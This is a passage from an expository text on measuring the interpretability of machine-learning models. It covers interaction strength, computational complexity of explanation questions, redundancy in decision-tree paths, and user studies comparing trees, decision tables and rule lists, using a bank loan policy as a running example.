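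The loan policy uses four features. To find its interaction strength, let approval be 1 and refusal 0, and suppose again that half of applicants satisfy each condition independently. The bank approves 7/16 of them, so the variance of its decisions is 7/16 × 9/16 = 63/256. A steady job raises the chance of approval from 1/4 to 5/8. This difference of 3/8 accounts for (3/8)² × 1/4 = 9/256 of the variance, and the other three features each account for the same amount. Together the four features explain 36/256, which leaves 27/256 for interactions, so IAS = 27/63, or about 0.43. Main effect complexity is 1, because each feature has only two values. These scores are the same for the rules, the seven-leaf tree and every other form of the policy.

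Since the measures need only inputs and outputs, they can compare models of any type. These are some of the results for a data set on superconductors with 81 features:

| Model | Squared error | Features used | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, at most two tests deep | 417.6 | 3 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Linear model | 337.4 | 81 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| SVM with a kernel | 256.0 | 81 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
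| Random forest | 167.4 | 81 | 0.25 | 3.0 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees and is too long for anyone to read in full. The small tree has at most four leaves, but its interaction strength is almost as high as the forest's. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not account for a model's structure and can be large for short trees. Someone following a path through the small tree never has to think about interactions, because each test leads to the next.

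IAS also depends on which of the model's outputs is measured. The policy "approve if A and B" is equivalent to a linear model that approves when the score A + B − 1.5 is above zero. The score has no interactions, so its IAS is 0, but the yes-or-no decision based on it has an IAS of 1/3. An analyst comparing models therefore has to use the same type of output for each.

The measures make more sense for Molnar and colleagues' purpose, which was to find out when people can rely on a summary of a black-box model. A common summary is a plot of each feature's average effect. If interactions are strong, a feature can raise the prediction for some cases and lower it for others, so the average curve describes neither group. A bank that examines its model only through such plots has good reason to want low interaction strength.

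A learning algorithm can also optimize these measures directly. Molnar and colleagues searched across six types of model for ones that predicted the quality of 4,870 white wines, rated from 0 to 10, with low error and low values on all three measures. The search returned 27 models with different trade-offs between these goals. The most accurate, a set of boosted trees, had an average error of 0.41 and an interaction strength of 0.64. An SVM with linear effects and no interactions had an error of 0.58, about the same as a decision tree that used only four of the eleven features (0.59). *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) presents the measures as possible targets for such automated searches. It describes the number of features as a popular and often suitable proxy for complexity, but notes that work on quantifying interpretability has focused mainly on tabular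 data.

### The difficulty of answering questions

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) starts from the questions people ask about a decision. Suppose a bank approves a loan for an applicant who has a steady job and no missed payments, but rents a home and has high debts. One question is how few features would have to change to reverse the decision. The answer is one, since losing either the job or the payment record would be enough. Another question asks for the smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of the applicant's features that guarantees approval whatever the others are. Here it consists of the steady job and the lack of missed payments. A third question is how many combinations of the other three features lead to approval if the bank knows only that the applicant has a steady job. Five of the eight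 do.

Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another for a given question if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first than for the second. The easiest complexity class in their results is polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Computer scientists generally believe that NP-complete and coNP-complete problems cannot be solved in polynomial time, that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than these, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

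| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given reason sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Number of approving combinations | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a linear model, a computer can find the smallest change or reason by ranking the features by how strongly each one pushed towards the decision and taking the strongest first. For a tree, it can find the smallest change and the number of combinations by working up from the leaves. Neural networks are harder because they can represent any logical formula, so answering questions about them can require solving hard problems about formulas.

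The results agree with the common belief that networks are less interpretable than trees and linear models, except that counting is equally hard for linear models and networks. Neither trees nor linear models come out as more interpretable overall. Barceló and colleagues also show, with a finer analysis, that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable in this sense than networks with 36, if the precision of the weights is limited and a standard kind of assumption about complexity classes holds.

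Later work extends the approach. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) applies it to questions about both single decisions and a model's overall logic. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines when a computer can efficiently explain models that combine several others, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) examines models that add separate effects.

The measure scores classes of representations, so it gives the head of lending little help in choosing between two trees, which belong to the same class. It scores each class by its worst cases and measures effort relative to the size of the written model. The 2,047-leaf tree counts as easy because a computer can run a few thousand steps almost instantly. *No silver bullet* proves that deciding whether any change of features would reverse a decision is NP-complete for rule lists but can be solved in polynomial time for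 trees. A bank that prints its tree as a rule list therefore moves from an easy class to a hard one, even if its particular list is easy to analyze. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that the measure is the right notion of interpretability. They tested it against what researchers commonly believe about models, not against how well people understand them.

### Reasons shorter than the path

Sufficient reasons also provide a measure for a single model. The natural way to explain a tree's decision is to read out the path, but the path may contain conditions that make no difference. Suppose an applicant has a steady job, has missed payments, owns a home and has low debts. The loan tree tests all four features before approving, although the home and the low debts would have been enough by themselves. If the path has p conditions and r of them remain after removing the unnecessary ones, the redundancy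 is

(p − r) / p,

which for this applicant is (4 − 2) / 4, or 50%.

A path in a decision tree can contain many more conditions than are needed to explain the decision. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has at least one of ten qualifications, and its tree checks them in turn. An applicant with only the tenth goes through ten tests, nine of which are redundant because the tenth qualification is enough for approval. *No silver bullet* reports that, in general, a tree on m features can have a path with m conditions where one would be enough. In its example of a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, five conditions can be reduced to two.

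A computer can find a shorter reason by going through the path and dropping each condition that the decision does not need. This is fast for a tree, because checking whether a reason is sufficient takes polynomial time. The result is irreducible, meaning that no other condition can be dropped, but it may not be the smallest possible reason. Finding the smallest is the NP-complete problem in the table above.

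In a rule list, counting only the conditions in the rule that applied can also give too low a number. Suppose the first rule approves anyone with a guarantor, the second refuses anyone with missed payments, and the default is approval. The second rule has one condition, but the full reason for a refusal has two, missed payments and no guarantor, because a guarantor would have led to approval.

*No silver bullet* measured redundancy in trees from two learning programs and in rule lists from a third, across many public data sets. On many data sets, at least some decisions had no redundancy. On the worst data sets, about 50% of the conditions in an average explanation were unnecessary for the rule lists, about 60% for one program's trees, and even more for the other program's trees. The paper also found that at least 10 of the 19 conditions on one path of a published tree for diagnosing coronary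 artery disease were redundant.

The length of an irreducible reason depends only on the function, whereas the path's length also depends on the tree. Redundancy therefore measures how much extra reading a representation adds to a particular explanation. It applies to both trees and rule lists if there is an agreed way to read an explanation from each.

The paper goes further and argues that trees and rule lists are not really comprehensible, because people could not find the short reasons by inspection. It supports this with examples and complexity results, but no test with people. Its standard is also demanding, because a clerk who reads out the whole path still gives a correct explanation, only a longer one. The redundancy checks took a small fraction of a second per decision, so the bank could print the shorter reason next to each decision instead of leaving the clerk to find it. The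 number of tests on the path would then matter much less to the applicant.

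## Measures obtained from users: surveys, tasks and interviews

None of the measures described so far involve readers. To find out how well her staff understand a tree, the head of lending has to show it to them, and the number she gets will depend on choices she makes beforehand.

### From a model to a result

A researcher first needs a precise question, for example whether clerks make fewer mistakes with a seven-leaf tree than with a fifteen-leaf one. She then chooses one representation and one display for both trees, and after that the people, the questions and what to record. Finally, she averages the answers for each tree and reports the difference with its margin of error. Strictly, the result holds only for those people, that display and those questions.

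Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues developed such a procedure in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (2014). They used a data set of 101 animals, described by 16 mostly yes-or-no properties and divided into seven classes, such as mammals and insects. A standard program learned trees with 3 to 10 leaves from this data and drew them all in the same style. In the online survey, the tree stayed hidden until the respondent clicked a button, which also started a timer. In early trials people took much longer over the first question than over later ones, so each task began with a practice question on another subject. The design also varies the order of the questions so that each appears equally often in every position, which spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly across them.

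Piltaver and colleagues chose animals as the topic because everyone knows a little about them and few people know much more than others. But a respondent who reads that an animal has feathers can answer "bird" without looking at the tree. One remedy is to include cases that the tree gets wrong, because then only someone who follows the tree will give its answer.

### Six tasks

The survey has six tasks. The examples below are based on its animal trees. The seven-leaf tree tests for milk, feathers, fins and a backbone in that order, and then separates amphibians from reptiles by whether they live in water.

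| Task | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | An animal has a backbone, lives in water, gives no milk and has neither feathers nor fins. Which class does the tree give? | Amphibian |
| Explain | The tree classifies this water animal with a backbone as a fish. What would have to change for it to come out as an amphibian? | It would have to lack fins, with the rest unchanged |
| Validate | Does the tree agree that reptiles live in water and have no feathers? | No |
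| Discover | Which property is unusual for a mammal? | Laying eggs (1 mammal in 41) |
| Rate | How comprehensible is this tree? | One of five levels |
| Compare | Which of these two trees is more comprehensible, and by how much? | An opinion |

The classify task is a simulation task, because respondents work out by hand what the model would output. For the discover task, Piltaver and colleagues built trees that show how many animals of a class reach each node, so that exceptions stand out. In the rate task, each rating level has a description. For example, "very easy" means that respondents can use the tree after one reading, remember it, and explain it to someone else without the picture. The two opinion tasks come last, after respondents have worked with the trees.

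A good score on one task does not guarantee a good score on another. Piltaver and colleagues tried the survey on 18 students and teaching assistants, who answered 98.1% of the classify questions correctly but only 62.5% of the discover questions. Different users also need different tasks. The bank's clerks mainly classify, a refused applicant wants the answer to an explain question, and an auditor who suspects that the tree's predictions are unfair to some group has to validate a statement about the tree.

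### Errors, time and opinions

*User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Dumas and Frénay, 2019) lists three things a researcher can record: users' errors, the time they take, and their opinions. A study can use more than one of these, and the 2014 trial shows why that helps.

Errors are the most direct evidence, but they are uninformative when a task is so easy that almost everyone gets it right. In the classify task, how difficult respondents found each question had a correlation of 0.77 with the time they took, but only 0.09 with the share of correct answers. Time is also useful when no answer counts as correct. Bibal and colleagues give the example of a model that groups cases without known classes, where a researcher can still measure how long people need to understand the grouping.

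Response times can also be misleading. Some explain questions required six choices from drop-down menus, and Piltaver and colleagues estimated that each choice took 1 to 2.5 seconds unrelated to understanding. A few slow answers can also dominate an average. If three clerks take 10, 20 and 160 seconds, the mean is 63 seconds, longer than two of them needed. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms of the times, which here gives a typical time of 32 seconds. They also have to check that fast answers were not careless. Piltaver and colleagues averaged the times of correct answers only.

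Opinions are easy to collect, but people may not know that they have misunderstood. In the discover task, respondents did better on the questions they rated as harder, with a correlation of 0.55. Some had misread the task, rated it easy and got nearly everything wrong, while others did not understand it and said so. Without these two groups, the correlation fell to 0.14. Neither figure is precise because the task had only eight questions, but the misreadings support Rüping's warning that people may say they understand a model when they do not.

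### Comprehensibility as performance

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) define one model as more comprehensible than another for a given task if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases drawn at random. Suppose clerks apply two decision trees, and reach the tree's own decision for 92% of applicants with the first and 85% with the second. The first is more comprehensible, even if the clerks find it less convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues use a separate term, plausibility, for how convincing people find a model.

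Fürnkranz and colleagues took the idea from *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), who modelled their definition on school reading tests. In those tests, a pupil reads a short text and then answers questions about it. Muggleton and colleagues defined comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases "after brief study and without further sight" of the model. Fürnkranz and colleagues leave out the condition that people can't look at the model again, which changes what the test measures. A clerk who can no longer see the tree has to remember the whole policy, so the number of leaves probably matters much more than when the tree is in view. Muggleton and colleagues did not apply the condition strictly themselves, since the page with the first question in their first experiment showed the material again.

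That experiment also shows how excluding participants can affect a score. Students read short logic programs, sets of rules that defined family relations such as "grandparent", and answered seven questions about each. The relation they had to understand was given the meaningless name "p". Of the 87 students who started, three did not finish, and the researchers excluded six who had answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions. Some of the six may not have been trying, but others may have been the people who understood least, and leaving them out raises the average.

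Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. The loan policy in the earlier example refused 9/16 of applicants, so a clerk who ignores the tree and always answers "refuse" would score 56%. Because the definition requires cases to be drawn at random, a branch that misleads every reader but that only 1% of applicants reach adds one percentage point to the error rate, even if those are the cases the bank most needs to get right.

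Muggleton and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, the performance of people who study only the examples from which the machine learned. This baseline comes from Donald Michie, who in 1988 called a learning system "ultra-strong" if it could teach people what it had learned and so make them better at the task than the data alone would. In one of the group's experiments, participants could not work out a family relation from examples but applied the machine's definition correctly. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) found that, under some conditions, studying a machine-learned theory made people worse at a simple game. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) extends the comparison from accuracy to continuous scores. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends the same kind of test for discoveries made by machines.

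### From comparisons to a scale

A question like "which is clearer?" seems to produce only a winner, but researchers can turn such choices into a scale. Suppose 75 of 100 people find tree A clearer than tree B, and 60 of 100 find B clearer than tree C. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons, gives each tree a positive strength s and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

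The odds of choosing A over B are s_A / s_B. The first result gives odds of 75 to 25, or 3, and the second gives 60 to 40, or 1.5. If C has strength 1, B has 1.5 and A has 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The odds of choosing A over C are 4.5 to 1, so about 82% of people should find A clearer than C, although nobody has compared the two. When there are more comparisons than the scale needs, a researcher chooses the strengths that make all the observed choices most probable.

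With samples of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the 82% figure runs from about 71% to 89%, even if the model is right and all the answers are independent.

The model also assumes that each tree has the same strength whatever it is compared with, and that the judges are interchangeable. These assumptions can fail if some people care about short paths and others about familiar features. Suppose the same 100 people judged both pairs, and each ranks the three trees consistently. At least 75 + 60 − 100 = 35 of them put A above B and B above C, and so prefer A to C. The other 65 could all prefer C to A. The head of lending should therefore have some people compare A and C directly. If the result is far from 82%, a single scale does not describe her staff's opinions.

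The strengths show only relative clarity. A strength of 4.5 for A means that the odds of A being judged clearer than C are 4.5 to 1, not that A is 4.5 times as clear. Three trees that each fill forty pages could get the same strengths as three small ones. The basic model also does not allow ties. Piltaver and colleagues let respondents answer that two trees are equally comprehensible, so anyone who wants to scale such answers has to use an extended model or make respondents choose one of the two trees.

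### Interviews and observation

Piltaver and colleagues considered interviewing people about decision trees but decided against it because interviews take a long time and both the interviewer and the respondent can unintentionally introduce bias. For example, a question about a tree may help the respondent understand it. These are good reasons not to use interviews to measure how interpretable a tree is, but interviews can still help a researcher decide what to measure.

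Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies for an average of 52 minutes each. They recruited people they knew and asked them to suggest others. In these semi-structured interviews, the interviewer worked from a list of topics but could follow up on the answers. Two researchers separately labelled passages in the transcripts and then agreed on a common set of themes, and the third made an independent pass. In another interview study, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), two researchers attended every session so that the findings did not depend on one observer.

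Hong and colleagues found three roles in making models understandable. Builders develop the model, breakers such as domain experts and auditors look for faults in it, and consumers use its output. The head of AI at one bank said its representatives need a reason to give a refused customer, but also look for changes that would turn the refusal into an approval. A bank with these needs would add explain questions to its test. Interviewees also described choosing understandable features with business analysts before any model existed, which a test of a finished tree could not detect.

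Hong and colleagues conclude that interpretability is partly negotiated between people, so they question definitions based on fixed, measurable aspects of one person's interaction with a model. Their evidence supports testing each group separately, but it gives little reason to stop measuring. It is also limited because 17 of the 22 participants described themselves as data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so much of what the study reports about consumers is second-hand.

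Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 finance professionals and found that they treat accuracy and legal compliance as preconditions, while ease of understanding affects whether people trust and use a system. Evite and colleagues justify the sample size by citing research in which new themes stopped appearing after 9 to 17 interviews. Twenty interviews may be enough to learn which concerns exist, but they do not show how common each concern is or which of two decision trees clerks will read more accurately.

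Observation can reveal how people reach their answers. Muggleton and colleagues ran a paper-and-pencil pilot with 16 computer science students, 13 of whom answered every question correctly, so the scores hardly varied. But about a third had written notes on the question sheets, and some of the notes showed that students had, without being told to, given the anonymous relations meaningful names, such as "parent", before answering the questions.

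### The five-user rule

For this kind of exploratory work, Bibal and colleagues suggest watching five users, on the grounds that five people reveal 85% of usability problems. The rule goes back to Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*. If an interface has N problems and one test user reveals an average problem with probability λ, then the expected number found by i users is

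Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)^i).

The average λ in their data was 0.31, so five users would find 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of the problems. But λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. At 0.12, the value for a large office system, five users would find only 47% of the problems, and it would take 15 to find 85%. In six of the eleven studies, people inspected the interface for violations of design principles, and there were no test users.

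The rule is also too optimistic when some problems are much harder to find than others, because it uses an average λ. Suppose half of the problems each affect 60% of users and the other half each affect 2%. The average λ is still 0.31, but five users would find 99% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones, or 54% overall. Nielsen and Landauer knew that problems differ but judged the simpler formula accurate enough for practical purposes.

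Results also vary from one group of five to the next. In *Beyond the five-user assumption*, Faulkner (2003) tested 60 users and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%. When users fall into two distinct groups, Nielsen (2000) recommends testing three or four people from each, so the bank would need three or four clerks and three or four managers.

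Five clerks could still show the head of lending that people misread a label or follow the wrong branch, and she can fix such a fault after seeing it once. But five are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. If four of them classify an applicant correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 28% to over 99%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% correct at the 5% significance level, she would need about 200 independent answers for each tree. Bibal and colleagues likewise recommend five users for a general impression and as many as the statistics require for a specific question.

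### Matching the test to the claim

How realistic the test has to be, and who should take it, depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded:** real users do the real task, or a part of it. Clerks might handle loan applications with the printed tree while the bank records how many wrong decisions they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to know how much an explanation written by a person would have helped.
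- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would change it, much as in the compare, classify and explain tasks.
- **Functionally-grounded:** no people take part, and the researcher computes a proxy such as the number of leaves. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, though they also allow it for methods at an early stage or where such experiments would be unethical.

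When students use a small decision tree to classify animals correctly, their performance is evidence that people can follow small trees. But the students never had to judge whether the tree was right, so the test doesn't measure whether clerks would notice when a tree wrongly refuses a loan.

Most application-grounded tests require domain experts. For general questions, such as which form of explanation people follow best under time pressure, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find in large numbers. Bibal and colleagues consider crowd workers, who are paid participants recruited through online platforms, suitable as long as they match the profile of the intended users.

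Bibal and colleagues also defend the use of students. Students on one course have similar backgrounds and have learned the same material, so differences between individuals are less likely to hide a difference between two trees. However, this similarity also makes it risky to generalize the results to other people. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know, so students' opinions may generalize especially badly. The head of lending has less difficulty choosing participants than most researchers, since she already employs the people who will use the tree.

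## Experiments with decision trees, tables and rules

About a decade after Pazzani wrote that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, researchers began to run such studies. Allahyari and Lavesson published one in 2011, and *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) describes it as probably the first experiment on the comprehensibility of classification models. These studies bear on the head of lending's decisions about which form to print the policy in and whether she can use the number of leaves to predict which tree her staff will find easier.

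### Trees against rules

Allahyari and Lavesson applied six learning algorithms, three that produce trees and three that produce rules, to two data sets. Students compared the resulting models two at a time and judged which was easier to understand. Piltaver and colleagues report 50 students, but the participants have also been reported as 100 non-experts.

Allahyari and Lavesson turned the judgements into a ranking with the analytic hierarchy process, in which people state how much better one option is than another. If a student finds tree A three times as clear as rule list B, and B twice as clear as rule list C, then A should be six times as clear as C, which gives A, B and C weights of 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method computes the weights that fit them best. Its scale is based on how strongly people prefer A to B, unlike that of the Bradley-Terry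 model, which is based on how many people prefer A.

The students found trees more understandable than rules. However, each algorithm learned its own model, so the two models in a pair could differ in size and content as well as in form. A student may have preferred a tree because its conditions seemed more sensible. The results also reflect only the students' opinions.

### Tables against both

Huysmans and colleagues also measured performance in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), which compared decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules. An oblique rule compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, for example "if income minus twice the debts is above 10,000, approve". The 51 participants, business students with no experience of any of these formats, classified cases, checked whether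 a statement was consistent with a model, and decided whether two models were equivalent.

Decision tables did significantly better than the other formats on accuracy, speed and confidence, and in a vote after the test the students clearly preferred them for ease of use. One likely reason is that each case fits exactly one column of a decision table, whereas a reader of a rule list has to check that no earlier rule applies before relying on a later one.

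According to Piltaver and colleagues' summary of the study, the students found logical questions, such as checking a statement, considerably harder than classifying a case. They also report only limited support for the idea that the best format depends on the task. The loan policy gave some reason to expect that it would, because its rules and its tree make different questions easy to answer. If the task makes little difference in practice, the bank can print one document for everybody.

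The result may partly reflect how quickly beginners learn a format. Most people have read tables since school, but few business students have had to follow a decision tree, and a clerk who used one every day would soon catch up. The models also all had only two classes. An experiment with 67 people playing an investment game favoured trees over tables, so it isn't settled which format is better, even for small models.

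Large tables have the same problem as large trees. Each column is a combination of conditions, like a path through a tree, so the argument about the number of refusing leaves also applies to columns. For the policy with ten pairs of conditions, any table of this kind needs at least 1,024 columns for refusals alone, while the rules fit on ten lines. People formed their preference for tables on small examples, so the bank can't use it to decide how to represent a policy like this.

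### Lining up the conditions

Tables differ from rule lists in layout as well as logic. A table gives each feature its own row, so the reader knows where to look for it, whereas a rule list can mention income at the start of one line and at the end of the next. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) tested the effect of layout while keeping the rules the same.

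Yuan and colleagues tested four ways of presenting 18 rules for predicting the risk of diabetes. The rules used eight features in total, with at most three conditions per rule. One group read the rules as ordinary text. A second group read the same text with the conditions lined up in columns, one for each feature. The other two groups also had columns, but with the values shown by position and colour, instead of the text for one group and alongside it for the other. They recruited 338 people through an online platform and analysed the answers of 303, leaving out those who dropped out or answered implausibly fast or very slowly.

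In a pilot study, participants guessed the answers from what they knew about diabetes without paying much attention to the rules. Yuan and colleagues therefore renamed features such as age and body mass index after minerals and told participants that the disease was hypothetical. Piltaver and colleagues had the same difficulty with their decision trees for classifying animals.

For one kind of question, participants had to find the most common prediction among the rules that fitted a person with, say, high calcium. Those who read ordinary text took a little over 40 seconds on average. Aligning the conditions cut this by 18 to 19 seconds, and adding graphics cut it by at most one more second. For another kind, participants had to find the most common value of a feature among the rules that predicted high risk. The text group took about 40 seconds, alignment alone cut this by 7 seconds, and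 alignment with graphics in place of text cut it by 11. For both kinds of question, the other groups' accuracy was within three percentage points of the text group's.

These savings are large for a change that doesn't alter the number of rules or conditions. But both kinds of question require the reader to scan the whole list for one feature, which columns make easy. A clerk classifying a single applicant has to check several features in each rule and would probably gain less. However, excluding very slow participants may have removed more people who were struggling with the plain text, in which case the true saving is larger.

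Alignment could also explain part of the advantage that Huysmans and colleagues found for tables, but probably not all of it, because their students were also more accurate with tables, whereas Yuan and colleagues found almost no change in accuracy. That comparison is weak, though, because most of Yuan and colleagues' participants answered correctly even with plain text and so had little room to improve.

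### A disagreement about size

Later authors have cited the two 2011 studies for opposite conclusions about model size. Freitas wrote that users understood larger models better, while Piltaver and colleagues wrote that users understood them less well.

The abstract of Allahyari and Lavesson's study mostly supports Piltaver and colleagues' account. It reports a negative correlation between complexity and understandability "at least for one of the two studied data sets". Larger models were therefore harder to understand in that case, so Freitas's account does not hold in general. The result for the other data set is less clear, and a positive correlation there, or none, would explain why the study has been described in two ways. Piltaver and colleagues wrote in 2014 of a negative correlation "in some cases", but dropped that qualification in 2016.

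They also suggested in 2014 why the study might be misleading about the effect of size. Students probably found the simple trees less comprehensible because the trees disagreed with what they already knew. If a small tree leaves out a condition that everyone expects, people may prefer a larger one for its content. The three-node medical tree that doctors reject is a similar case.

The disagreement over Huysmans and colleagues' study can't be settled in the same way, because the study's abstract does not mention size. Piltaver and colleagues report that larger models in the study led to less accurate answers, longer times and lower confidence. This detail makes it more likely that understanding fell as models grew than that it rose, but the report is second-hand and another author contradicts it.

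### One format at several sizes

Piltaver and colleagues' 2016 experiment gives much clearer evidence, because they varied the structure of the trees while keeping the subject and drawing style fixed. They used the animal data and the six tasks from their earlier design. The survey had 98 questions and took each respondent about 55 minutes, roughly half of which went to rating the difficulty of the questions and trees.

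Altogether 69 people took part, but 17 of them did only the classify task. The 52 who finished consisted of 26 students of computer science or informatics, 19 data-mining experts with doctorates, and 7 other IT specialists. Their results on the four tasks that have correct answers were as follows:

| Task | Questions | Respondents | Correct answers | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 30 | 69 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
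| Explain | 18 | 52 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | 23 | 52 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | 8 | 52 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The other 19 questions asked for opinions: 11 ratings of single trees and 8 comparisons of pairs.

Piltaver and colleagues used a basic tree with 7 leaves, larger trees with 9 or 10, and small trees with 3 or 4. They made the larger trees by having the learning program prune less, but built the small ones by hand because heavy pruning produced trees that looked unnatural. They also made versions in which each test had three or four outcomes instead of two. For example, they combined "lives in water" and "breathes" into one test with three outcomes: in water without breathing, in water and breathing, and on land. A few trees made for the discover task had up to 11 leaves.

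Piltaver and colleagues compared several measures of the 11 rated trees with the trees' average ratings. The number of leaves predicted the average rating almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.88 for the number of nodes, 0.57 for tree depth and only 0.17 for the number of branches per test. This comparison connects heuristic measures with users' judgements, which Bibal and Frénay complained in the same year that hardly anyone had done.

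The number of leaves and the number of nodes correlate differently with the respondents' ratings because some trees have more than two branches per test. A tree with only two-way tests and n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes, so for such trees the two counts would correlate equally with the ratings. With four-way tests, a tree with 10 leaves needs only 3 tests and has 13 nodes, the same number as a two-way tree with 7 leaves. The ratings followed the number of leaves more closely than the number of nodes.

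Eleven trees are few for comparing correlations. If they are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.89 to 0.99 for the correlation with the number of leaves, and 0.59 to 0.97 for the correlation with the number of nodes. Because the trees fall into three groups by size, the correlation mainly shows that people can tell small, medium and large trees apart, and is little evidence of whether they would notice the difference between 7 and 8 leaves.

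The way the small trees were made is a more serious problem for the head of lending. Piltaver and colleagues chose the features so that each leaf would contain a natural group of animals, to avoid the odd kind of tree they suspected had distorted the earlier study. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it gave the small trees two advantages, size and sensible content. An algorithm limited to four leaves would produce the heavily pruned kind of tree, and people might like it much less than expected from its leaf count.

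The ratings are also averages over 52 people. Individual ratings mostly fell within one step of the average on the five-step scale, so one clerk's opinion is harder to predict than the staff's average. No tree got an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend", and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying the results to much larger trees. A forty-page tree is far outside the range they tested.

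### How far the reader has to go

In the tasks that had a correct answer, the number of leaves mattered less than what Piltaver and colleagues call the question depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer the question. In the seven-leaf animal tree, the first test is whether the animal gives milk, so classifying a mammal has a question depth of 1, while classifying an amphibian has a question depth of 5.

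Every respondent answered questions at several depths, so Piltaver and colleagues could compare each person's times across questions. They made 18 such comparisons in the classify task, each for trees with the same number of leaves and branches. People took significantly longer to answer the deeper questions in 13 comparisons and rated them harder in 16. The number of leaves had weaker effects, and only when the question was not trivial, since someone who finds the answer at the first test doesn't need to look at the rest of the tree.

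The explain task shows the same pattern, but its times are weaker evidence because deeper questions also required more menu choices, whereas the classify task needed only one choice at any depth. In the validate and discover tasks, the effects of the number of leaves and question depth were closer in size because people had to look through more of the tree.

None of this had much effect on errors. Greater question depth lowered accuracy slightly, but not significantly, in every task except classify, where accuracy didn't change. Piltaver and colleagues attribute the few wrong answers in that task to slips. By Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition, which counts only mistakes, the small and large trees were about equally comprehensible for classifying animals. The correlation of 0.97 is with opinions, which agree with response times much better than with errors.

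The depth of the common paths is therefore likely to matter more to the bank's clerks than the number of leaves. The number of leaves is more informative for an auditor, who has to read most of the tree.

Experts did better than students in some tasks but not in others. Experts answered 96% of questions correctly in the explain task and 89% in the discover task, compared with 83% and 64% for students. The two groups did equally well in the validate task. Piltaver and colleagues conclude that surveys of students alone could be biased, a concern that applies to both 2011 studies. However, the best students matched some of the best experts, so the bank could probably close much of the gap with training.

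The wording of the statements in the validate task had a larger effect than any property of the trees. Compared with positive statements, people took longer over negated ones, rated them as harder and made more mistakes with them. The loan policy contains a negated condition, "no missed payments". Replacing it with "has paid on time" would leave the number of leaves and the question depth unchanged but might help the clerks more than removing a leaf.

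### Two measures that include depth

Because question depth mattered so much, Piltaver and colleagues proposed two new measures that take account of how far each leaf is from the top. The first adds up the depths of all the leaves:

c₁ = Σₗ wₗ dₗ,

where dₗ is the depth of leaf l and wₗ is a weight that the analyst can choose. The second counts the branches a reader sees on the way down. If bᵢ is the number of branches at test i, then

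c₂ = Σₗ wₗ Σᵢ bᵢ,

with the inner sum running over the tests on the path to leaf l.

The seven leaves of the loan tree have depths of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, so c₁ is 21 when all weights equal 1. Every test has two branches, so c₂ is twice as large, 42. c₂ is twice c₁ for every tree with only two-way tests, so the two measures always rank such trees in the same order.

c₁ and c₂ can compare trees differently when tests have more than two branches. A nine-leaf tree that uses only three-way tests and reaches every leaf in two steps has a c₁ of 2 × 9 = 18 and a c₂ of 6 × 9 = 54. The most compact two-way tree with nine leaves has seven leaves at depth 3 and two at depth 4, so its c₁ is 29 and its c₂ is 58. The three-way tree is therefore much simpler by c₁, although the two are nearly equal by c₂.

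The respondents' opinions agreed better with the second measure, c₂. With equal weights, the correlation with the average ratings was 0.74 for c₁ and 0.90 for c₂. A three-way test shortens the path but gives the reader more to take in at each step, which c₁ does not measure.

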